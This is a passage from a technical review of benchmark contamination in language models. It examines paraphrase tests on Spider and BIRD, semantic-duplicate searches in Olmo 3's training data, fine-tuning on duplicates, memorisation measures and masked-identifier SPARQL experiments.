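BIRD has many such mismatches. In one that Jin, Zhu and their co-authors describe, the question asks about enrolment in grades 1 to 12, but the reference query uses a column that also counts kindergarten. A paraphrase based on the query would ask about kindergarten to grade 12, and a model that interpreted it correctly would now get credit. *MCI-SQL* (2026) describes corrections to 412 of the 1,534 items in the BIRD development set, which the *SPENCE* team used. In the largest group of corrected items, the question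 was clear but the query was faulty.

An example in the *SPENCE* paper suggests that repairs did occur. The original BIRD question asks how many active and closed "District Community Day Schools" there are in the county of Alpine. All ten paraphrases ask about schools in general, most likely because the reference query leaves out the type of school. If so, a model would lose the point for answering the original question correctly but gain it for answering the altered one.

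Repairs could explain why accuracy on BIRD sometimes rose, and they could hide some of the accuracy lost to rewording. But they should help about equally at every rank, so they do not explain why accuracy falls so little between rank 1 and rank 10. Lower starting scores explain a little of this, because a model with fewer right answers has fewer to lose. In the earlier study, Llama 3.3 70B answered about 55% of the original BIRD questions correctly, compared with 77% on Spider. The flatter decline on BIRD is therefore still some evidence for the contamination account.

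Limited separate evidence suggests that models have not memorised BIRD's queries wholesale. *How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?* (2026) reports that only 4.2% to 5.6% of the queries that several 2024 models wrote for BIRD matched the reference query exactly, apart from formatting. The study gives no comparable figure for Spider, and a model could have learned from BIRD without reproducing its queries.

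### A trend based on four benchmarks

*SPENCE* describes its result as a temporal gradient, meaning that the decline is stronger for older benchmarks. With four benchmarks, the values of tau would fall into exact date order by chance one time in 24, so the pattern is suggestive at best. The benchmarks are also not independent. Largely the same group of researchers created Spider, SParC and CoSQL within about a year, and a different group created BIRD almost four years later. The trend is therefore close to a comparison between one family of benchmarks and a single newer one.

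The order within the family has other possible explanations. In SParC and CoSQL, the earlier turns of the conversation stay the same, so the model can still use them to infer what the user is interested in. The last question may also depend on those turns, as in "Which of those are French?" A paraphrase based on the full query could spell out what "those" refers to, making it easier than the original. This would explain why accuracy rose slightly at the first ranks on both benchmarks but not on Spider.

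BIRD had also been public for over a year when the first of the six models came out, so the models could have seen it. The team acknowledges that the trend is a correlation and that older benchmarks may differ in difficulty and annotation style. A stronger test would apply the same rewording to a hidden benchmark such as Termite. If the models lost as much accuracy there as on Spider, memorisation would not be needed to explain the drop.

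### Three levels of failure to generalise

Dekoninck and colleagues offer a stricter way to interpret such losses. They define contamination by its effect, as inflated performance that does not generalise, and not by whether test items were in the training data. Formally, a model M is contaminated by more than δ on a benchmark D if

S_D(M) − H(S_ref(M)) > δ,

where S_D and S_ref are its scores on the benchmark and on a second, reference benchmark. H is the curve, fitted to other models, that predicts the first score from the second. The choice of reference benchmark gives three levels.

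| Level | Reference benchmark | What an excess suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax-specific | The same items in new words | The model depends on the exact wording |
| Sample-specific | New items of the same kind | The model copes with new wording but depends on these items |
| Benchmark-specific | A different benchmark for the same task | The model depends on features of this benchmark |

They consider the first level the most severe and the last the least severe, partly because two benchmarks for the same task can legitimately differ.

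The *SPENCE* experiment tests only the first level and lacks the fitted curve. All six models lost accuracy on the reworded Spider questions. If they had served as one another's reference models, most of this shared loss would have been attributed to the new questions being harder. That result would not be decisive either, because the effect of contamination common to all the models would also be attributed to harder questions.

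Rewording tests can also miss contamination. Dekoninck and colleagues trained a small Llama 2 model on reworded questions from GSM8k, a benchmark of school mathematics. Its score on the original questions showed no excess compared with a new rewording of them, but an excess of 56 points compared with new questions of the same kind, close to the true effect of 50. A model that has learned from semantic duplicates, which occur in real training text, could therefore pass a rewording test, so stable accuracy on BIRD is not evidence that its questions were absent from the training data.

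None of the 20 well-known reference models showed an excess at the first level on four benchmarks of mathematics, science, general knowledge and common sense. Four comparisons showed an excess of 3 to 8 points at the second level. If SQL benchmarks are similar, dependence on exact wording should be rare, and most of the decline on Spider would have another cause.

Newer models differ greatly in how much wording affects them. *SQLStructEval* (2026) tested models on 200 Spider questions with hand-checked paraphrases and recorded the SQL query structure each model produced most often over repeated attempts. At least one paraphrase changed the most common structure for 90% of the questions with GPT-5-mini, but only 19.5% with Gemini 3 Pro. A different structure can still be correct, so these figures do not measure lost accuracy. Reordering the tables or columns without changing the question also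 changed the most common structure for 64% of the questions with GPT-5-mini and 6.5% with Gemini 3 Pro. Much of GPT-5-mini's sensitivity therefore seems to be general instability rather than reliance on the published wording.

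## Searching an open training corpus for test items

The evidence about Spider is indirect because the developers of the models involved have not published their training data. Ranaldi and colleagues inferred exposure from guessed column names, and the *SPENCE* team inferred it from drops in accuracy. Outsiders sometimes search a substitute for the training data. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) looked for test questions through a web search engine and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. This method cannot find anything in data that a developer bought or commissioned. Developers can search their own corpora, as Meta did for *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), but outsiders cannot repeat the search with a better method.

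A few developers publish their whole training corpus, so anyone can search it for test items. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open corpus of three trillion tokens, reports that the corpus contains over 90% of the test set of HumanEval, a benchmark of Python tasks. Copies of many other test sets had entered the corpus through public code on GitHub.

Finding a test item in the corpus does not prove that it raised a model's score. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) found that models with up to 1.6 billion parameters could forget even test items repeated 144 times if their training data exceeded five times the amount that a standard rule recommends for their size. Many modern models are trained on more than five times the recommended amount.

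### Matching runs of identical words

A search for shared runs of words can miss a reworded test item. One item in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks for beginners, reads "Write a function to flatten a given nested list structure", which means turning `[1, [2, 3], [[4], 5]]` into `[1, 2, 3, 4, 5]`. The training data of Olmo 3, an open model, contains a reworded version, in which the task is to write a function that takes a list of integers that may contain further lists and returns all the integers in one flat list.

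The two descriptions set the same task, but the longest run of words they share is "write a function". GPT-3's 13-word check could not match this test description, which has only ten words. Including the solutions would not help, because one solution keeps a stack of unfinished lists and the other uses a function that calls itself. A three-word check would match this pair, but also thousands of unrelated exercises.

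Translation hides test items in the same way, as *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) notes. The growing practice of having language models rewrite web pages as training text also hides them. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) checked such rewritten text for shared runs of ten words, flagged at most 0.057% of documents and called the contamination negligible. That result is weak evidence about reworded test items, because the rewriting could have broken up the matching runs.

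### Searching Olmo 3's data by meaning

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched instead for semantic duplicates of items from MBPP and CodeForces, a set of 468 harder problems from programming competitions. They screened all the data from Olmo 3's later training stages and a random 1% of its pre-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text in total.

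The first step was to compute an embedding of each text, a list of numbers that another model produces so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The team compared a test item's embedding **a** with a training text's embedding **b** by their cosine similarity,

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|),

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. For each test item and each of five training datasets, they took 100 candidates from the most similar 0.1% of texts. One language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged whether each candidate was a duplicate, and the stronger Gemini 3 Pro rechecked the pairs it accepted.

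By this method, every MBPP task and 76% of CodeForces problems had at least one semantic duplicate. Standard filters would have removed few of them. GPT-3's 13-word check flagged 6.1% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.1% of the MBPP pairs, and all the tested methods together flagged 10.9% and 0.6%. These figures may slightly understate how well the filters work, because Olmo 3's developers had already filtered the corpus and may have removed the duplicates that are easiest to detect.

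The two headline rates are not equally reliable. The team hand-labelled 190 pairs to check the first judge, which wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates and missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which the training problem was a more general version of the test problem. They conclude that the true rates are higher than their estimates, and they have a good reason to think so, since they did not search 99% of the pre-training data. But false positives matter a great deal here, because a test item counts as a match if the judge accepts just one of its hundreds of candidates.

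This objection does not undermine the MBPP result, because the closest match alone is a duplicate for 90% of tasks. For CodeForces, the closest match is a duplicate for only 28% of problems. The 1,150 confirmed CodeForces pairs amount to about 2.5 per problem, out of as many as 500 candidates, so wrongly accepting one candidate in 200 would produce about the same number of pairs. The second judge should have removed many errors, and some pairs are clearly real duplicates, but the 76% figure could still be too high for the data the team searched.

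The search also found that at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, appeared word for word in the data for Olmo 3's final training stage, reinforcement learning. The developers have since fixed this. Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage, which the team attributes largely to the leaked puzzles. The score had risen more, from 18% to 28.4%, during the previous stage, where the team found no duplicates.

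### Further training on duplicates

To measure how duplicates affect scores, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. They split each of three benchmarks in half, trained on duplicates of one half and tested on the original items of both. The third benchmark was MuSR, whose murder mysteries require the model to decide which of two suspects is guilty. The team made semantic duplicates of these by generating new stories with the same solution, in some cases changing all the clues about the innocent suspect.

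The table shows accuracy in per cent. The team used the related benchmarks in the last column to test whether the gains carried over: detective stories for MuSR, science questions for ZebraLogic and HumanEval for MBPP.

| Benchmark | Trained on | Before | Duplicated half | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3 → 27.7 |
| MuSR | Semantic duplicates | 66.0 | 87.5 | 87.9 | 28.3 → 29.8 |
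| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1 → 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Paraphrases | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1 → 49.3 |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3 → 49.2 |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3 → 67.0 |

The largest gain, 22 points, was on MuSR items that had no duplicates in the training set, so memory for particular items cannot explain it. A rough measure of item memory is the gain on the duplicated half minus the gain on the other half. This difference is about 14 points for exact copies of MBPP tasks, but only 1.5 for semantic duplicates, well within the margin of error. On MuSR it is close to zero for both kinds of duplicate. Olmo 3 mostly learned the particular MBPP tasks from exact copies, but it seems to have learned something about the kind of task from semantic duplicates.

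Training on exact copies of MuSR items raised Olmo 3's accuracy by about 21 points when Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked solutions in the training examples, but by about 16 when the weaker GPT-4.1 mini wrote them. Some of the larger gain therefore came from Olmo 3 learning to imitate a better reasoner.

The team calls the result shallow generalisation because the gains reached new items from the same benchmark but mostly did not extend to related benchmarks. The evidence that they did not extend further is weak. Olmo 3 scored 28% on the detective stories, where guessing would give about 24%, so it may have been too poor at them for any improvement to show. The science questions have little in common with logic puzzles. HumanEval is the best match of the three, and the semantic duplicates raised accuracy on it by almost 12 points.

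As a further control, the team trained on the texts most similar to the test items without being duplicates, and found no real gain. This rules out an effect of topic alone. For MuSR, however, the searched data contained no comparable murder mysteries, so these texts gave the model no practice at the task. Training on new mysteries that did not duplicate any test item would have been a better control.

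A second experiment used a lower proportion of duplicates. About 40% of the closest 0.1% of matches for an MBPP task were duplicates, which suggests a rate of 4 in 10,000 training texts. The team mixed duplicates of half the MuSR items into ordinary training examples at this rate and trained three models for ten passes. Accuracy was 13 to 17 points higher on that half than after training without duplicates, and 10 to 11 points higher on the other half. Two Qwen models trained with exact copies scored 99% and 100% on the duplicated half, but only 66% and 75% on the other.

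This dose is not very realistic, because the rate comes from beginners' programming tasks and the team found no natural duplicates of MuSR. Duplicating 125 items at once also meant that murder mysteries made up 5% of the training examples. Olmo 3 showed no gain on the other half after five passes, and part of the later gap arose because the cleanly trained model got worse.

### Leaks and ordinary practice

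MBPP's tasks include writing programs to pick out the even numbers in a list, compute the volume of a sphere and reverse the vowels in a word. These are standard exercises that a student could know without cheating, and any large collection of code will contain them whether or not anyone has copied the benchmark.

Spiesberger and colleagues also use a broad definition, under which a training text is a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. They had a language model sort the duplicates by type.

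| Relation to the test item | CodeForces pairs | MBPP pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Same task, reworded | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Same task in another human or programming language | 1.9% | 8.9% |
| Opposite task with the same logic | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| More general task | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different task, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

Only the first three rows meet the narrower criterion that the text has the same meaning as the test item. They cover 27% of the CodeForces pairs and 30% of the MBPP pairs. The headline rates would presumably be lower if only these pairs counted, especially for CodeForces.

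An MBPP task asks for the maximum difference between the numbers of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The broad definition treats this as a duplicate of a problem that asks for the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list. The same algorithm solves both once each 0 becomes 1 and each 1 becomes −1, but solving the MBPP task still requires finding this substitution, which is arguably the harder part. In another pair, the training text for the volume of a sphere is a line of C that gives the wrong answer because C rounds `4/3` down to 1. It counts as a duplicate because the task is the same, but a model that copied it would fail the test.

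Exact matches are similarly ambiguous. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) lists four causes of such matches, including copied benchmarks and coincidence with an online source. *DataComp-LM* (2024) says that what counts as contamination is potentially subjective and that a general rule is hard to specify.

Duplicates in the training data are not a problem if a benchmark tests whether a model can write everyday functions, but they undermine the result if it tests whether a model can solve unfamiliar problems, even when only the algorithm is the same and no words match. CodeForces scores are often taken to measure the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, so its duplicates are more worrying, though there are fewer of them.

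The fine-tuning results suggest a more practical test, which is to check how far a gain spreads. A gain confined to the duplicated items, as with the exact copies from MBPP, is mostly recall, while one that extends to new items and to HumanEval looks like ordinary learning. A gain on only one benchmark, which Dekoninck and colleagues would class as benchmark-specific contamination, is harder to interpret, because the model may have learned the habits of whoever wrote the benchmark.

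Simple SQL raises the same difficulty. A correct query for Spider's question "How many singers do we have?" only needs to count the rows of one table, and many SQL tutorials include a query like that. A search by meaning would probably find duplicates for most of Spider's easy questions and far fewer for its extra-hard ones, even if the corpus contained no copy of Spider.

### Measures of memorisation and common wording

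In *Lexical Popularity*, presented at the EACL conference, Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026) tested whether the usual measures of memorisation predict which test items a model gets right. Ruzzetti and Zanzotto had also worked on Termite. The paper covers four small open models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters, two from the OLMo family and two from the Pythia family. It deals with English rather than formal languages. Its four "formal" tests cover grammar, such as agreement between subject and verb. Its four "functional" tests require context or common sense, such as choosing the likelier cause of an event.

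One kind of measure gives a model the first half of a test item and checks either whether it completes the second half exactly or what probability it assigns to that half. The other kind measures how well the model predicts the whole item, and one version compares this with how well it predicts slightly altered copies. A statistical classifier that used these scores to predict whether the model had answered correctly did no better than always guessing "correct". On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, the larger Pythia model even scored lower on the items whose second half it assigned a relatively higher probability (76%, compared with 83% on the rest).

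The paper concludes that the measures do not correlate with performance, which slightly overstates the result. When a model gets most items right, a classifier can easily predict "correct" every time, even if its input contains some information. A better test is how often the classifier ranks a correctly answered item above a wrongly answered one. Chance is 50%. Many of the reported values lie between 50% and 60%, and a few are as high as 66%, so there may be a weak relationship.

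The frequency of an item's wording in the training data mattered more. The team counted how often each run of seven tokens occurred in the corpus, scored each run from 1 to 10 by its rank and averaged the scores. On PIQA, accuracy differed by up to 20% between items where this average favoured the right answer more strongly and items where it did so less. The difference was small on the grammar tests.

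The team then replaced nouns and verbs with synonyms, usually rarer ones. Accuracy fell by between 16% and 28% of its original value on three of the functional tests, and by between 7% and 10% on the fourth. On three of the grammar tests it fell by between 12% and 16%. These percentages understate the difference between the two kinds of test, because guessing scores 50% on most of the tests. The smallest model's margin over guessing shrank by about half on PIQA, but by about a third on subject–verb agreement.

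Some of these losses may come from replacements that changed the meaning or made the test unfair, rather than from rare wording. For example, "explore that museum" became "search that museum". In LAMBADA, where a model has to supply the last word of a passage, "registration" became "enrollment", so a model that still predicted the more natural word would be marked wrong. A language model classified about 95% of sampled pairs as keeping their meaning, but it was instructed to accept synonyms and unusual words.

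These results are compatible with the Olmo 3 study, because a model that has learned from a reworded duplicate may be unable to recite the original, and measures based on recitation would not detect the effect. The earlier evidence from public tables also suggested that a model can benefit from text it cannot recite.

### Missing searches for Spider and WebNLG

A literature search found no study that looked for Spider or WebNLG in an open training corpus. The closest entry for semantic parsing is in the *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (2024), a register of reported cases. It lists a version of WebQSP, a set of questions about a knowledge base, as contaminated for GPT-3, but such a listing is not a measured rate of contamination.

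The nearest evidence for data-to-text generation comes from *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021). The paper searched C4, a corpus of 156 billion tokens of web text, for exact copies of reference texts, ignoring capitalisation and punctuation. C4 contained 3.7% of the reference texts from WikiBio, which turns tables of facts about people into short biographies, and 10.4% of those from a benchmark that turns AMR, a graph notation for the meaning of sentences, into English.

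These matches involve only the output, and the search did not establish that the tables or graphs were also in the corpus. Dodge and colleagues point out that a model could still learn to copy a reference text instead of working from the data. The rates cannot be used to estimate WebNLG's, partly because exact matching finds long texts less often than single sentences.

The results of searching for WebNLG by meaning would be even harder to interpret than those for MBPP. Any sentence stating that Microsoft developed Skype means the same as the reference text for that triple, so it would be almost impossible to separate contamination from familiarity with the content. Spider should be easier, because researchers could search separately for whole question–query pairs, database schemas and similar queries on other tables. Its development set is on GitHub, through which many test sets entered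 Dolma, so corpora that include much public code are likely to contain copies of the pairs and schemas.

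## SPARQL queries with the database identifiers masked

Outsiders who cannot search a model's training data can still hide the parts of an answer that the model might have memorised. SPARQL queries suit this approach because many consist largely of arbitrary numbers, which an experimenter can replace without changing the question. Gashkov, Perevalov and colleagues (2025) tested eleven open models this way in *SPARQL Query Generation with LLMs* and concluded that the models often rely on memorised data instead of reasoning. Their results suggest that familiarity with the database helps, but are weak evidence that the models had memorised the benchmarks.

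### Wikidata's numbered identifiers

Wikidata is a large public knowledge graph, which is a database made up of triples. Every entry has a number that starts with Q, and every relation, or property, has one that starts with P. Skype is Q40984 and "developer" is P178, so the question "Who developed Skype?" becomes

`SELECT ?company WHERE { wd:Q40984 wdt:P178 ?company . }`

The prefix `wd:` marks an entry, and `wdt:` marks a property. Wikidata finds the triples that start with Skype and "developer" and returns the third element of each.

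In the SQL version of this question, the readable column name `developer` showed the model what to use, but the number 178 gives no such clue. *Reducing Hallucinations in Language Model-based SPARQL Query Generation Using Post-Generation Memory Retrieval* (2025) points out that a model without a list of identifiers has to recall them from its training. *Natural Language Knowledge Graph Query Execution* (Fitch, 2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuned models scored 13% on Wikidata and 61% on DBpedia, a similar graph with readable names.

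### Three prompts for each question

Gashkov and colleagues put each question to the models in three ways. The first prompt contained only the question and an instruction to write a SPARQL query for Wikidata. The second also listed the identifiers in the reference query, so for the Skype question it stated that `wd:Q40984` is Skype and `wdt:P178` is developer. The third replaced these with random numbers, `kg:6211` for Skype and `kg:1548` for developer, and called the database only "a Knowledge Graph". The team then put the real identifiers back into the generated query and ran it on Wikidata. A query counted as correct only if it returned exactly the expected results.

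If a model has learned how SPARQL works, swapping one number for another should make no difference. But the third prompt also removed the name of the graph and replaced the separate prefixes for entries and properties with a single one. The question and the names stayed the same, so a model that remembered the structure of a published query could still use it.

The models came from the Qwen 2.5, DeepSeek-R1, Mistral and Llama families and had between 7 and 123 billion parameters. The team compressed them to about 4 bits per parameter, instead of the usual 16, to fit them on its hardware. Compression loses some detail, and exact identifiers for obscure entries seem especially likely to be lost, so the uncompressed models might have recalled more, particularly with the first prompt.

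### Small losses for large models on QALD-9-plus

The team used two benchmarks with Wikidata queries. QALD-9-plus belongs to a series that researchers have used for more than a decade, while MCWQ is much less common. The table shows the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly. For QALD-9-plus, the first prompt covered 471 questions, and the second and third covered 460.

| Model | QALD-9-plus, question alone | QALD-9-plus, real identifiers | QALD-9-plus, masked identifiers | MCWQ, real identifiers |
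|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large | 6 | 61 | 46 | 8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1 | 56 | 50 | 15 |
| Mistral-Small | 1 | 52 | 33 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 1 | 46 | 39 | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0 | 45 | 27 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3 | 40 | 35 | 10 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 24 | 8 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0 | 17 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 1 | 14 | 3 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

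Ten of the eleven models did worse on QALD-9-plus with masked identifiers. The exception was Qwen 2.5 32B, which probably had trouble with the output format. With the real identifiers, it produced only 5 valid queries out of 460, while the smaller 7B model produced 357.

Several of the larger models kept most of their accuracy when the identifiers were masked: Qwen 2.5 72B kept 89% of it, Llama 3.3 70B 87% and Mistral-Large 76%. Most of their success therefore did not depend on recognising Wikidata's identifiers.

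Qwen 2.5 14B lost 18 points, partly because the number of valid queries it wrote fell from 342 to 246. If the missing queries would have been right as often as the valid ones, they account for more than half of the loss. The unfamiliar prefix may have disrupted the smaller models' SPARQL, which would be an effect of familiarity with the notation rather than of remembered facts.

### Recited queries or knowledge of the graph

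The first prompt tests most directly whether the models had memorised pairs of questions and queries, and almost every query they wrote was incorrect. Mistral-Large wrote 447 valid queries for the 471 questions, but only 30 were correct. As with Codex on Spider, such low scores suggest that the models had not memorised the published pairs.

Gashkov and colleagues suggest that the model may need the identifiers in the second prompt to trigger its memory. This is possible, since a model might remember a query's shape but not its digits. But the masked prompt contains the same question and names, so it should trigger a memory of the shape almost as well. The fall under masking is then not evidence for this kind of memory.

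A better explanation is that masking stops the model from using what it knows about how Wikidata is organised. In Wikidata, P178 runs from the product to the company, and a model that has processed many queries containing P178 may have learned this. If the model is told only that `kg:1548` means "developer", the property could just as well run from the company to the product, in which case the right pattern would be `?company kg:1548 kg:6211`. A human analyst given the same prompt would also have to guess the direction.

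The single prefix adds a second ambiguity. Wikidata has an entry for the occupation of director, Q2526255, and a separate property that links a film to its director, P57. The letters Q and P distinguish the two, but that distinction is lost when both identifiers become random numbers with similar names. Knowing such conventions is a useful form of content familiarity and not recitation, though it would not help with a private graph that has different conventions.

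### Near-zero scores on MCWQ

Cui, Aralikatte and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Generalization in Multilingual Semantic Parsing over Wikidata*, made MCWQ by converting CFQ, a benchmark for an older knowledge graph called Freebase. CFQ uses questions generated from grammar rules to test compositional generalisation, which means handling new combinations of familiar parts. One converted question is "Did Lohengrin's male actor marry Margarete Joswig?" Its query combines three patterns to check whether anyone played Lohengrin, is male and is married to Joswig. The marriage pattern is `?x0 wdt:P26 wd:Q1560129`, where `?x0` stands for the unknown actor. A filter excludes Joswig herself. A model has to place six different identifiers correctly, compared with two for the Skype question.

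With the real identifiers, the best score on the 155 MCWQ questions was only 15%, from Qwen 2.5 72B. When the identifiers were masked, three models answered one or two questions correctly and the rest answered none.

The team suspected that the stilted English had caused the low scores, so it had GPT-4o reword 140 of the questions and checked the results by hand. The best score was now 14%, from Llama 3.3 70B with the real identifiers, and none of the eleven models answered any questions correctly with masked identifiers. Gashkov and colleagues conclude that the models did badly on MCWQ because they had not memorised it. But the rewording only rules out awkward English as the main cause. The reworded questions still need equally complicated queries, which could also explain the low scores.

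The prompts may also have made part of the benchmark impossible. All three included an instruction to return "only resources", meaning entries in the graph, but 54% of the questions in the full MCWQ are yes-or-no questions. If the tested questions include a similar share, a model that followed the instruction would have failed about half of them under every condition.

MCWQ is also not entirely obscure. *On Evaluating Multilingual Compositional Generalization with Translated Datasets* (2023) notes that the dataset's English questions come from CFQ, a standard benchmark. MCWQ's queries are less likely to be familiar, because Cui and colleagues replaced the Freebase identifiers and chose new people and films where necessary.

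The main problem for the memorisation account is that masking lowered scores more on MCWQ, the benchmark supposedly unfamiliar to the models, than on QALD-9-plus. Qwen 2.5 72B lost 6 points on QALD-9-plus but about 14 on MCWQ, and Llama 3.3 70B lost 5 and about 10. Mistral-Large lost fewer points on MCWQ, but only because it scored just 8 there before masking. If familiarity with the questions had raised the scores, the losses should have been larger on QALD-9-plus.

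Greater complexity explains part of this, because a query fails if any of its patterns is wrong. Suppose masking makes a model 87% as likely to get each pattern right. Accuracy would then fall to 87% of its original level on queries with one pattern, and to 43% (0.87⁶) on queries with six. Scores on MCWQ fell much further than that.

### Real identifiers in the masked answers

A processing error could explain the rest. Gashkov and colleagues counted how often models used real Wikidata identifiers in a query although the prompt had masked them. They regard these cases as clear evidence of memorised data. The rate on QALD-9-plus was 32% for Mistral-Large, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B.

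This rate seems to be a share of the answers to all three prompts, because the rates for invalid queries in the same table match the totals for the three prompts combined. Since only 33% of the answers came from the masked prompt, about 97% of the answers to that prompt would then have contained real identifiers.

The models seem unlikely to have recalled so many identifiers. Of Mistral-Large's masked answers, 97% contained real identifiers and 46% were correct, so at least 43% were both. But it answered only 6% of the questions correctly when the prompt named Wikidata without supplying any identifiers.

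The team more likely counted the identifiers after putting them back. The example in the paper fits this explanation. In a query about the moons of Jupiter, the model made up the name `kg:is_mass` and followed it with Wikidata's correct identifier for mass, `wdt:P2067`. It would be odd for a model to recall a property's identifier and still invent a name for it. The model may have written the random number, which the team's program then replaced with the identifier.

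On MCWQ, the corresponding rates for these three models were only 2% to 5%. If the count came after the replacement step, that step must have missed most of the MCWQ queries. A query that still contains random numbers cannot find the right entries in Wikidata, so the scores would be near zero whatever the model had learned. The team's published code and outputs could show whether this happened, but until someone checks them, the masked MCWQ scores are weak evidence about memory.

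### GPT-3 on an invented bestiary

*SPARQLGEN* (Kovriguina, Teucher and colleagues, 2023) had already suggested memorisation as an explanation for uneven results. The team gave GPT-3 each question with the triples needed to answer it and one worked example. GPT-3's F1 score, which penalises both wrong and missing answers, was 67 on QALD-9, the predecessor of QALD-9-plus, 29 on the newer QALD-10, and 15 on Bestiary, a set of 100 queries about Dungeons & Dragons creatures. The team had built the Bestiary graph itself and had not previously made it available to GPT-3, so the model could not have memorised it.

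However, the three tests differ in other ways. QALD-9 uses DBpedia's readable names, while QALD-10 uses Wikidata's numbers and has more complex queries. The worked examples all came from QALD-9's training set, so they matched the graph and style of only that test. A generated query also got full marks if both it and the reference query returned nothing, which could have raised the QALD-9 score because some of QALD-9's queries no longer worked.

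GPT-3 did use the information it received. On a subset of QALD-9, its accuracy was 12% with the question alone, 32% with the triples added, and 46% with both the triples and the worked example. On Bestiary, it copied names from the supplied triples and seldom substituted names from DBpedia or Wikidata. But it made more errors in query structure, including incomplete triples.

### Newer tests on private graphs

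Wardenga and Käfer later measured how much a description of the graph helps, in *Leveraging Data Shapes in Large Language Model Contexts for Question Answering*. They compared prompts with and without a data shape, which lists the types of entry in a graph and their properties. They tested GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B on DBpedia, Wikidata and a corporate graph that the models had not encountered.

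Their F1 score counts only exact matches as correct, so a score of F means that the model answered F / (2 − F) of the questions correctly. The table converts their median scores this way.

| Graph | Without a description | With a description |
|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 23% | 27% |
| Wikidata | 9% | 27% |
| Corporate graph | 0% | 16% |

The models seem to have known DBpedia's vocabulary well enough that the description added little. Without a description, they were bound to fail on the corporate graph, because nobody can guess a private vocabulary exactly. The remaining gap of 11 points could reflect familiarity or harder questions. Memorised questions may also have helped on DBpedia. Tramp (2025) reports in *First International TEXT2SPARQL Challenge* that the organisers generated one of the two DBpedia question sets from older public benchmarks, including QALD.

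In *SPARQL-LLM*, Smeros, Emonet and colleagues (2025) also found that removing the description made little difference on DBpedia but lowered accuracy on the corporate graph. Their system finds relevant examples and parts of the description, puts them in the prompt and checks the resulting query for errors. In the 2026 edition of the challenge, it used GPT-5.2 and had F1 scores on the English questions of 0.85 for a corporate graph and 0.72 for DBpedia. The best version of each of the four competing systems also did about as well on the corporate graph as on DBpedia, or better.

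According to AKSW's *Second International TEXT2SPARQL Challenge* (2026), the organisers released the new corporate questions in April 2026, eight months after GPT-5.2's training data ended. But Smeros and colleagues had supplied the previous year's corporate questions and queries as examples.

Familiarity may still help, but DBpedia is harder in other ways that could hide the benefit. The corporate vocabulary in the 2025 edition had only 13 types of entry and 30 properties, while DBpedia has several overlapping vocabularies and three different types called "Person". Some of the reference answers for DBpedia are also wrong. In that edition, the reference query for the country with the highest population returned Mudikandam, an Indian village that the database lists as having 9.2 quintillion inhabitants.

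Fitch's results suggest that a clear description can make up for much of what a model has not learned about a graph. Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, received the full vocabulary of DBLP, a computer-science bibliography. It returned exactly the right results for 56% of 1,000 questions with DBLP's own terms, and for 81% when Fitch substituted clearer terms with explicit definitions. Both conditions used Fitch's revised questions and reference queries.

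On a graph of brain-imaging records with a purpose-built vocabulary, the same model answered all 21 test questions correctly. It got 81% right without the explanatory comments and 5% with only the structure of the graph. A low score on an unfamiliar graph may therefore mean only that the prompt did not explain the vocabulary well enough. Gashkov and colleagues' masked prompts gave each identifier a name but did not explain how the properties connect the entries.

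## Semantic parsing with words the model has never seen

Gashkov and colleagues replaced Wikidata's identifiers but left the English questions unchanged. Other researchers have replaced the English words. Most of this work builds on *COGS* (2020), Kim and Linzen's benchmark for compositional generalisation. Its training set leaves out certain uses of certain words, and its test items require those uses. The design assumes that a model learned everything it knows from the training set, which is false for any pre-trained model.

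### Withheld words and withheld structures

Grammar rules generate all the sentences in COGS, so its creators could control what the training set contains. According to *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022), each withheld word appears in only one of the 24,155 training examples. "Hedgehog", for instance, appears once, as a subject: "A hedgehog ate the cake." A thousand test sentences then use it differently, as in "The baby liked the hedgehog." The correct logical form is

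`*baby(x1); *hedgehog(x4); like.agent(x2, x1) AND like.theme(x2, x4)`

The numbers are word positions, counting from zero. The event of liking is `x2`, its agent is whoever does the liking, and its theme is whatever they like. An asterisk marks a noun that follows "the". To produce this output, a model has to use "hedgehog" as a theme, although the word appeared only once in its training set, as an agent. This is lexical generalisation, which means using a known word in a known structure where it has not appeared before.

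In structural generalisation, the arrangement of phrases is itself new. The training set has phrases such as "on the plate" attached to objects, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate", but never to subjects. A test item is "The cake on the table burned":

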